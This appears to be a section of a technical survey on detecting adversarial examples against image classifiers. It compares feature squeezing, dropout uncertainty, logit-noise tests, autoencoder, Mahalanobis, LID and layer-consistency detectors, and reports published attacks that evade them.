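Xu and colleagues advise against trusting the prediction on the squeezed image without comparing it to the prediction on the original, because an attacker can exploit the squeezer. For example, if the squeezer rounds pixels to 1 bit, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The comparison detects this attack because the classifier's predictions on the grey image and the squeezed one differ.

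### Which squeezer removes which perturbation

Rounding should remove small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the classifier gave the right answer once they had squeezed the adversarial images. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the targeted attacks (CW and JSMA) aimed for the next class in the list:

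| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW L∞ | CW L2 | CW L0 | JSMA | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 5-bit | 17% | 13% | 12% | 40% | 0% | 21% | 94.6% |
| 4-bit | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 23% | 93.1% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 84% | 89.3% |
| Non-local means | 27% | 46% | 80% | 84% | 11% | 44% | 91.2% |

The two L0 attacks, CW L0 and JSMA, behave as expected. They change a few pixels drastically, and rounding leaves a white pixel white. Median smoothing removes most of these changes. Non-local means is much less effective against these attacks, though it works about as well as median smoothing against the CW L∞ and L2 attacks.

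The median also does at least as well as rounding on the other attacks, but it causes more mistakes on clean images. A squeezer can be too strong for a detector that relies on clean predictions barely changing. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit per colour, so many clean predictions changed completely that the threshold had to be 1.9997, and the detector caught only 1.3% of adversarial examples. On MNIST, the threshold for the same squeezer was 0.0005.

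### Results when the attacker ignores the detector

Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three CW attacks each ran twice, once targeting the next class and once targeting the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Each attack started from the same 100 correctly classified images per dataset. Xu and colleagues left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it needed more memory than their computer had. They used half the images to set the threshold and half to test it.

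| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without adversarial examples, but they chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and reporting the one that detected the attacks best. These rates are therefore probably a little optimistic for new attacks. Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where the best single squeezer had a detection rate of 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone reached 83.6%, and adding the other two squeezers raised this by less than one percentage point.

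The averages also hide large differences between attacks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77% | 79% |
| CW L∞, next class | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| CW L2, next class | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| CW L0, next class | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| JSMA, next class | 100% | 84% | not tested |

Each figure is based on only about 50 images, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of CW, which the detector caught almost every time. Against an attacker who used only FGSM and BIM, it would have caught fewer than four examples in ten. These two attacks were the hardest to detect, which is odd because they are so simple.

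Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than the more advanced attacks, whereas the squeezers are suited to small changes. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed pixel values by at most 0.008, with an average L2 change of 0.37. The L∞ version of CW made larger changes by both measures (0.012 and 0.45), but the detector caught 98% of its examples.

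On both colour datasets, the three untargeted attacks had the three lowest detection rates. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) contains a result that counts against one possible explanation, that an untargeted attack's wrong answer might be more stable because the attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing restored the right answer for 68% of untargeted CW L2 examples and 67% of targeted ones. The low rate for BIM remains unexplained.

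The note also shows how much squeezing depends on a good classifier. Its CIFAR-10 network classified only 78% of clean images correctly, and smoothing shifted the network's predictions on many of them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.87, catching 95% of the CW examples but also flagging 20% of clean images.

### An attack on feature squeezing, and the reply

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They first attacked each squeezer separately, looking for images that the classifier still misclassified after squeezing.

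For median smoothing, they treated the filter as an extra layer of the network and ran the CW L2 attack on the whole. Rounding is harder to attack this way, because its output stays constant under tiny changes and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. They therefore attacked the network without rounding, checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled it, and restarted many times from random points. Both attacks succeeded on every image:

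| Dataset and squeezer | Average L2 change without squeezing | Average L2 change with squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST, median 3 × 3 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, median 2 × 2 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Median smoothing, the best single squeezer on colour images against unaware attackers, cost an informed attacker nothing. Rounding did force larger changes.

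To defeat the full detector, He and colleagues ran the classifier on the original and the smoothed image together and followed the gradients from both. They left rounding out of the gradient but included it when they checked the score, and kept only images that scored below 0.3076. This again succeeded on every image. On MNIST the average L2 change was 4.76. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, which is less than 3/255 per value if spread evenly, and the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images. The combined attack also needed a smaller change than the attack on 3-bit rounding alone, so the 0.945 in the table probably overstates how much protection rounding gives. (He and colleagues also defeated two other kinds of ensemble, including one made of separately designed detectors.)

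Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack on their newer MNIST detector. It protected a different network from the detector He and colleagues had beaten, and its threshold of 0.0029 was about a hundredth as large. With no limit on distortion, the untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, the next-class attack on 44% and the least-likely-class attack on 24%. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously strange. When Xu and colleagues limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, success fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the other two.

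The 1% figure is only a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve. The attack minimises L2 distance, which allows large changes to individual pixels, and in its successful examples the largest pixel change averaged at least 0.79. Xu and colleagues clipped these changes to meet the L∞ limit of 0.3. An attack that searched within that limit from the start might do considerably better.

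They also tried making the squeezer unpredictable, by drawing the cutoff for 1-bit rounding at random from a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0625. An attacker can respond by building examples that work at several cutoffs, and they tested this with cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows success rates with no limit on distortion:

| Attack | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack uses three cutoffs |
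|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Randomness helped a lot until the attacker accounted for it. After that it helped much less, although the successful images became even more distorted. In the last row, the attacker did better against the random cutoff than against the fixed one. A random cutoff should not make the attacker's task easier, so a better search would have found examples that the original attack missed.

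None of this tests the detectors that Xu and colleagues recommend for colour images. They did not run the attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues had attacked only rounding and median smoothing. So the reply does not show how well non-local means works against an informed attacker, or whether random squeezing helps on photographs.

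Detection will probably work less well on colour images than on MNIST. The MNIST threshold can be as low as 0.0029, which leaves the attacker very little room, because squeezing barely changes the predictions on clean digits. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.14. The adversarial images made by He and colleagues averaged 0.168, far above the MNIST threshold but well below the CIFAR-10 one. An attacker who knows nothing about the squeezers could also use the blind spot described earlier, by stopping at a near tie between the right class and a wrong one. The defender would have to add a confidence threshold to prevent this.

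### Disagreement under dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, leave the image alone and change the network. They run each image through it T = 50 times, with dropout removing different hidden units each time. If pₜ is the vector of class probabilities from run t, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σₜ pₜ‖²

The first term is the average squared length of the prediction vectors, and the second is the squared length of their average. The difference is the variance of the predictions, summed over the classes.

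An example with two runs shows how U differs from confidence. If both runs give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, then U = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If one gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5, but U = 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. U is higher in the second case because the network's prediction depends on which units are present. Feinman and colleagues justify the measure with earlier work showing that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which averages over many possible networks and is uncertain where their predictions differ.

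They counted how often an adversarial image had higher uncertainty than its original. They ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stops at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continues past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
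| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| CW | 98.5% | 92.9% |

These results show the direction of the effect, but they are not detection rates, because a real detector has no original image to compare against and must use one threshold for all images. Random noise of the same size as the attack usually raised uncertainty less, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a disturbance.

The third row shows the same weakness that a confidence threshold has. When BIM kept perturbing CIFAR-10 images past the decision boundary, 96% of the resulting examples had uncertainty no higher than the originals. The attack had pushed them so deep into the wrong class that removing random units rarely changed the answer. A detector that rejects high uncertainty would reject the clean images first. Feinman and colleagues recommend pairing the measure with a density estimate from the last hidden layer, which readily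 flagged these examples.

Randomness makes a detector harder to evade, but an attacker who knows about the detector can overcome this by averaging over many random versions of the network. Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector this way.

### Logit shifts under random noise

Feature squeezing and dropout both measure how far a prediction moves, but Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also measure which class it moves towards. They add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting changes in the logits. On an adversarial image, the noise partly undoes the attack, and the logit of the true class tends to rise relative to that of the predicted class. They expect no particular class to gain in this way on a clean image.

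For a predicted class a and another class b, the change caused by noise η is

g(x, η) = [z_b(x + η) − z_a(x + η)] − [z_b(x) − z_a(x)]

Even on clean images, the shift is larger for some pairs of classes than for others. Roth and colleagues therefore subtract each pair's clean average from its shift, divide by the clean standard deviation, and average the result over the noise. They flag the image if this standardised shift reaches the threshold for any class b, with a separate threshold for each pair.

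Suppose an adversarial image has logits of 8 for "dog", the predicted class, and 5 for "cat". When noise is added, the average logits are 7 and 6.5, so "cat" has gained 2.5 relative to "dog". If "cat" gains 0.5 on average for clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is 4, which is very unusual. However, the predicted class is still "dog". With only these two classes, the probability of "dog" at the average logits falls from 0.95 to 0.62. This is an L1 distance of about 0.66, far below the CIFAR-10 squeezing threshold. The noise test can therefore detect a partial recovery that squeezing would miss. It also identifies the likely true class, so the defender can correct the label as well as reject the image.

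Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not explain why they can be detected. Detection seems to depend instead on the true class surrounding the adversarial image in most random directions, a shape they call an adversarial cone. Adding noise did not generally restore the right label, because the true class gained probability but did not overtake the wrong one.

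Against PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples for the largest CIFAR-10 network, with false positives on 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% at false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. These results are much better than feature squeezing's on BIM, a close relative of PGD, though the networks and attack strengths differed. The test did somewhat worse on the L2 version of CW, detecting 91.6% at a false positive rate of 4.8%.

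They also tested a detector-aware attack, which averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the network would still give the wrong answer after noise was added. The detection rate fell to 71.4% for the largest CIFAR-10 network, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded from this that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. They first strengthened the detector by replacing its fixed test with a small neural network, trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones using the logits for the image and the average logits for 256 noisy copies. With very faint noise and a 1% false positive rate, the original test caught 38.2% of CW examples and the trained detector caught 97.8%.

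Then they attacked both. Making an example robust to noise is only part of what the attacker needs, because the detector may notice other oddities in the logits. Their logit mimicry attack copies the logits of real images. For each target class t, the attacker computes the average logits of clean images that the network assigns to that class, h, and the average when those images have noise added, h′. The attack then minimises

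0.25 · ‖z(x′) − h‖ + 0.75 · ‖z(x′ + η) − h′‖

The adversarial image then has logits typical of the target class, with and without noise. All the attacks in the table stayed within an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The detection rates are for a 5% false positive rate and a medium noise level.

| Attack | Original noise test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
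| CW | 99.9% | 100% |
| CW averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Both detectors flagged mimicry examples less often than clean images. The middle row uses the kind of attack that Roth and colleagues had used to test their defence. At a 1% false positive rate, the original test detected only 3.6% of these attacks, so even this kind of attack could evade detection far more often than their own experiment suggested.

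Retraining the detector did not solve the problem. A detector trained on mimicry examples caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker also minimised the detector's loss. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples, but only 2.9% of new examples aimed at it. They conclude that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. An experiment with one network and one dataset cannot establish so broad a conclusion, but other networks would probably not be much safer, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten logits and the attacker can control them by adjusting 3,072 input values.

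The mimicry attack uses the network's gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another attack that defeats the noise test with the same level of access, and examines whether an attacker who can only submit images and see the answers could also defeat it. Such an attacker can't compute the mimicry loss directly, so an online service has a little more reason than others to consider the test.

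### Learned references and learned comparisons

Squeezers are fixed rules chosen by hand, but MagNet, a detector that Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, learns how to simplify an image. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on clean images only. The autoencoder should reconstruct the features that clean images share and lose an attacker's unusual additions. MagNet then compares the classifier's predictions on the image and on its reconstruction.

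Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing on the same adversarial examples, adjusting their own thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates:

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

MagNet's learned reference worked better on digits and worse on photographs, which are harder to reconstruct accurately. MagNet also takes more work to set up, because the defender has to train an autoencoder for each dataset. And since the autoencoder is a neural network, an attacker who knows the defense can compute gradients through the entire system, which rounding would make harder.

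The table also shows that feature squeezing detects fewer adversarial inputs when false alarms have to be rare. On CIFAR-10 its detection rate falls from 84.5% at a false positive rate of 4.9% to 61.9% at 1.28%. On MNIST it falls from 98.2% to 78.8%.

Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, object that feature squeezing reduces the change in prediction to a single distance, which discards which classes gained and which lost. They still use a hand-designed squeezer, which rounds the image, but they learn the comparison. They subtract the logits for the rounded copy from those for the original and feed the whole vector of differences to a small neural network that outputs the probability of an attack.

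They also object that one distance threshold cannot suit attacks of every size. In their tests, a threshold with a 3.8% false positive rate caught 91% of adversarial examples with changes of 32/255 but only 58% of those with changes of 2/255. Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of the smaller changes raised the false positive rate to 17.9%. HAWKEYE trains on attacks of many sizes to avoid this problem, so, unlike feature squeezing, it needs adversarial examples from the start.

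To reduce false alarms, HAWKEYE can use two detectors with different rounding steps and reject an image only if both flag it. If their errors were independent, two detectors that each caught 95% of attacks and flagged 10% of clean images would together catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of clean images. Feature squeezing instead uses the maximum distance across its squeezers, so a large distance from any one of them is enough to reject an image.

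A later and longer manuscript of *HAWKEYE* reports the false positive rates of one detector and of two together, with single detectors catching more than 90% of attacks:

| Dataset | One detector | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet | 7% | 2.1% |

If two detectors each flagged 11% of clean CIFAR-10 images independently, both would flag only about 1.2% of the images. The actual figure was 7.3%, so most of their false alarms were on the same images, although the manuscript argues that their errors are nearly independent. The headline figures also leave out the hardest cases, CW attacks against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for which the manuscript concedes that single detectors had unacceptably high false positive rates.

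A detector that learns from examples may not recognise attacks it has not seen. On FashionMNIST, a pair of detectors trained only on FGSM usually did well against PGD and CW, especially if the training examples had small changes. In one setting, however, one of the two detectors failed on a new attack, and because both had to agree, the pair caught almost nothing. A simpler version of HAWKEYE, which fits one Gaussian to the logit differences of clean images and another to those of adversarial images, needed only about 100 adversarial examples to work well on FGSM.

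The manuscript also tests an attacker who knows the detector. The attacker replaces rounding with a smooth approximation, so that gradients can pass through, and adds the detector's loss to the CW attack. On FashionMNIST, this reduced the detection rate of a single detector from 84% to 0%. The same approach worked against feature squeezing, and it is a more direct way to get past rounding than He and colleagues' random restarts.

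Detectors with other rounding steps still caught most of these examples, so the manuscript recommends choosing the step at random for each image. But it gives only eight possible steps, and its attacks targeted at most two at once. An attacker could include all eight in the loss, much as the attack on random squeezing used three cutoffs. Requiring two detectors to agree also helps the attacker, who then has to fool only one. If the attacker is likely to know the system, the manuscript therefore suggests rejecting an image when either detector flags it, but this brings back the false alarms that requiring agreement was meant to prevent.

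## Detectors that read the hidden layers

An attacker can make a ten-class network confident in a wrong answer by controlling its ten logits, without making the hundreds or thousands of hidden activations look normal. Pang and colleagues' network, for example, gave higher confidence to BIM examples than to clean images, yet a closeness score from its last hidden layer separated the two almost perfectly. Hidden-layer detectors differ in how they define a normal pattern of activations and in whether the defender has to train them on attacks.

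### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues use a density score to find inputs that lie far from the training data, and add their dropout measure for adversarial examples that density cannot detect. They assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, with a separate part for each class, and that an attack pushes an image off this surface. They look for this in the last hidden layer, where they expect the surface to be simpler than it is in pixels. For an input with predicted class t, the score is

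K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and σ is a bandwidth that the defender chooses. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3σ adds 0.0001, so K is roughly a count of close neighbours, and a low K is suspicious. If σ is too small, the estimated density is high only right beside individual training images. If σ is too large, the estimate is also high in the gaps between them, where adversarial examples might lie.

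Feinman and colleagues counted how often an adversarial image had a lower density than its original:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| BIM, stops at the boundary | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continues past it | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| CW | 98.4% | 92.4% |

Density is most useful where dropout fails. When BIM continued past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty rarely rose, but density fell for 98.8% of images. The network assigned high confidence to the wrong class even though few training images of that class had similar activations. The density figures, like the dropout figures, come from comparing each image with its own original, so they are not detection rates.

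The density score needs only clean images, but Feinman and colleagues combined it with dropout uncertainty in a logistic regression, which they trained on examples of the attacks they tested it on. They report AUROCs of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN for this combined detector. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 for FGSM to 0.95 for the longer version of BIM. They made the test somewhat harder by including images with random noise, which the detector was supposed to accept.

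### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance and still sit in very different surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore measure how quickly neighbours accumulate as the distance from the input grows. On a flat sheet of points, doubling the radius takes in about four times as many points, and in a solid block about eight times as many. The growth rate thus gives the local dimension. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an input to its k nearest clean images, in order, the estimate is

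LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The second value is higher because no neighbour is close and all four are at almost the same distance, which is typical of high-dimensional spaces.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a high LID for two reasons. An attacker can change every pixel, so the image can leave the low-dimensional surface of natural images in many directions. Once it has left that surface, its nearest neighbours are likely to come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any single class.

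The detector computes an LID at every layer, from the input to the softmax, which makes 26 values for their CIFAR-10 network. To save time, it measures distances only to a random batch of 100 clean images and uses the nearest 20. A logistic regression then combines the values. The defender has to train it on adversarial images, along with clean and noisy ones. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Density | LID | LID, trained only on FGSM |
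|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BIM, stops at the boundary | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| BIM, continues past it | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| JSMA | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| CW | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

LID beat density on every attack, and a detector trained on the simplest attack still recognised the others fairly well. LID also reads the softmax layer, so it is not purely a hidden-layer detector, and on CW examples the softmax gave the strongest signal. Ma and colleagues ran CW with its default settings, which produce low-confidence examples. In these examples two classes nearly tie, which makes the softmax vector unusual. Some of the detector's success on CW may therefore come from low confidence, which a confidence threshold also detects. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found LID ineffective on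 examples that an attacker had built on another network.

### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Density and LID both compare an input with individual images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead summarise each class by the mean of its activations, μ_c, and use one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's activations f(x) to class c is

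d²_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is M(x) = −min_c d²_c(x), so a low value suggests an adversarial input. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives deviations more weight in directions where clean activations vary little.

A network with two units in its last hidden layer shows how this distance differs from confidence. Suppose dog images have mean activations of (2, 0) and cat images (−2, 0). Within each class, the first activation, f₁, has a standard deviation of 1, the second, f₂, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance to the dog class is then (f₁ − 2)² + f₂²/0.25. The best softmax classifier for these two classes gives dog a logit that is 4f₁ higher than cat's. The second activation doesn't affect the prediction because its mean is the same for both classes.

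| Image | Activations | Probability of dog | Squared distance to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (2.5, 0.4) | 0.99995 | 0.9 |
| Unclear dog | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial cat | (3, 3) | 0.999994 | 37 |

If the activations are Gaussian, 99% of clean dogs have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 accepts both dogs and rejects the adversarial cat, even though the cat has the highest confidence of the three. Ordinary distance would be less useful because it barely separates the cat from a clean dog at (5, 0). The dog is 3.0 from the mean and the cat is 3.2, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9 and 37. An attacker could evade the detector in this example by moving the second activation back towards 0, which would not lower the classifier's confidence.

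Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that if each class's activations are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax of a linear function. This only suggests that the activations are Gaussian, because other distributions also lead to a softmax. Their experiments give better support, because assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

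The full detector reads the end of every block of layers in the network. It averages each feature map over the image, which leaves one number per channel, and computes a score M_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Before scoring, it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises M_ℓ, since Lee and colleagues found that this can separate clean inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. The final score is a weighted sum:

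S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

The means and covariances come from clean training images, but Lee and colleagues fit the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on clean and adversarial images. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and BIM, 0.96 for CW and 0.92 for DeepFool. (The paper's introduction presents the CW result as a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table gives it as an AUROC.)

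### A detector network attached to a middle layer

The defender can also skip the choice of a statistic and train a second network to find one. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network D to one layer of a trained classifier. It takes that layer's activations h and outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained D to minimise

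−log(1 − D(h(x))) − log D(h(x′))

over pairs of a clean image x and its adversarial version x′. For CIFAR-10 they used 45,000 such pairs.

They measured accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that reduced it below 10%. Accuracy on this balanced set is a poor guide to false alarms in practice, because a detector with 90% accuracy could have a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 20%. Testing on simple attacks also overstates how well this design works. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector, it caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but the best version they could train for a stronger attack caught 81% with a 28% false positive rate.

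Training can also fail when adversarial changes leave a detectable trace in the activations. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on small L2 changes from an iterative attack did no better than guessing, but one trained on changes three times as large from the same attack reached 78% accuracy on the small ones.

There is also no obvious attack to train on. On the ImageNet subset, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool, whereas one trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on all five attacks. But on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool recognised other attacks poorly.

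### Checking that consecutive layers agree

An adversarial picture of a cat still looks like a cat but is classified as a dog, so somewhere in the network the layers must switch from supporting "cat" to supporting "dog". *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one behind LID) looks for such a change. It freezes the network up to layer ℓ, attaches a new softmax layer there and trains that layer on clean images with their ordinary labels. The new layer's output, p_ℓ(x), is a class prediction based on the features at layer ℓ.

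For each pair of consecutive layers, they join the two predictions into one vector, [p_ℓ(x), p_ℓ₊₁(x)], and fit a one-class support vector machine to the vectors for clean images. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around a single class of data without counterexamples. With the kernel they chose, its score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on selected training points, the same functions used in kernel density estimation.

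The model allows some disagreement between layers. Early layers contain only simple features, so the predicted class of a clean image often changes on the way through the network. In one of the paper's examples, an early layer may suggest a bat because it detects wings and fur, and the next layer may suggest a bird because it detects two wings. The model accepts this change because it is common, but a change from dog to bird would be rare on clean images and therefore suspicious.

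NIC's second check fits another one-class model to each layer's activations separately. Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that attacks leave two kinds of trace. An attack that changes a few pixels drastically tends to activate unusual combinations of units from one layer to the next. An L∞ attack, which changes many pixels slightly, may leave mostly the same units active but shift their values, especially in the first few layers. NIC combines the results of both checks across the layers to make its final decision.

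Because the defender fits the detector only to clean images, the same detector can be used against any type of attack. The tests covered 13 models and 11 attacks, which included rectangular patches, changes in lighting and black spots like dirt on a lens, as well as the usual attacks. The detector caught over 90% of the adversarial images from each attack. Its false positive rate was usually below 4% but approached 15% on ImageNet. At 15%, nearly all alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

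Researchers are still developing detectors that compare layers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites a 2025 detector by Yun and colleagues that looks for localised changes across the intermediate layers.

### Clean data or examples of the attack

A detector fitted only to clean images can be tested on any attack, and its result estimates how well it would do against one that the defender did not expect. If the defender has trained the detector on the same attack, the result shows only how well it recognises something it has seen before. Most of the designs fall between these extremes:

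| Detector | Fitted to clean images | Fitted to attack examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | The density itself | The classifier that adds dropout uncertainty |
| LID | Nothing, but needs a clean batch for comparison | The weights of all layers |
| Mahalanobis | Means and covariances | The weights of all layers |
| Attached network | Nothing separately | The whole detector, on clean and attacked pairs |
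| NIC | Everything | Nothing |

Even the column on the left can include detectors that were tuned using attacks. When Ma and colleagues tested kernel density, they chose the bandwidth that gave the best average AUROC over all five attacks. The best bandwidth was 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 3.79 for MNIST, so a defender without attack examples could easily choose badly.

One of their results shows how much training on the attack can matter. They trained a logistic regression on a single feature, dropout uncertainty, and tested it on the version of BIM that continues past the boundary. Its AUROC was 0.97 when they trained it on that attack and 0.03 when they trained it on FGSM. With one feature, training can change the ranking only by changing whether high or low values count as suspicious. FGSM raises uncertainty and this version of BIM lowers it, so the two detectors ranked the images in almost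 exactly opposite orders. A detector with a published AUROC of 0.97 can therefore do worse than chance on an unfamiliar attack.

The hidden-layer scores are more stable, but they too lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared detectors trained on the attack they would face with detectors trained only on FGSM. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | LID, same attack | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
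|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| CW | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Mahalanobis distance transferred well from FGSM to CW and to BIM, which applies FGSM in smaller steps. On DeepFool, whose examples lie just past the decision boundary, it lost much of its advantage over guessing. The drop on DeepFool was even larger for images of house numbers, where AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.72.

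The table also shows how much results depend on the network and the attack's details. LID has an AUROC of 0.82 on CW here, although its inventors reported 0.99 on the same dataset.

### Which layers carry the signal

The original papers report conflicting results on which layer is best for detection. Ma and colleagues found that any single convolutional layer of their CIFAR-10 network could hardly distinguish CW examples from clean images. The later, fully connected layers did better, and the softmax did best. Metzen and colleagues detected FGSM and BIM best from a middle layer, where the features were already fairly abstract but the feature maps still had their full resolution, and DeepFool best from a deeper layer. Lee and colleagues, however, found that Mahalanobis distances from early blocks of a DenseNet often detected DeepFool better than those from the last block.

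These papers used different networks and scores, and the score probably matters a great deal. An attached convolutional network can learn a faint spatial pattern in a middle layer. LID reduces the same layer to a list of distances, which depend mostly on what the picture shows, so it can easily miss a small disturbance. So the best layer for one detector may be useless for another.

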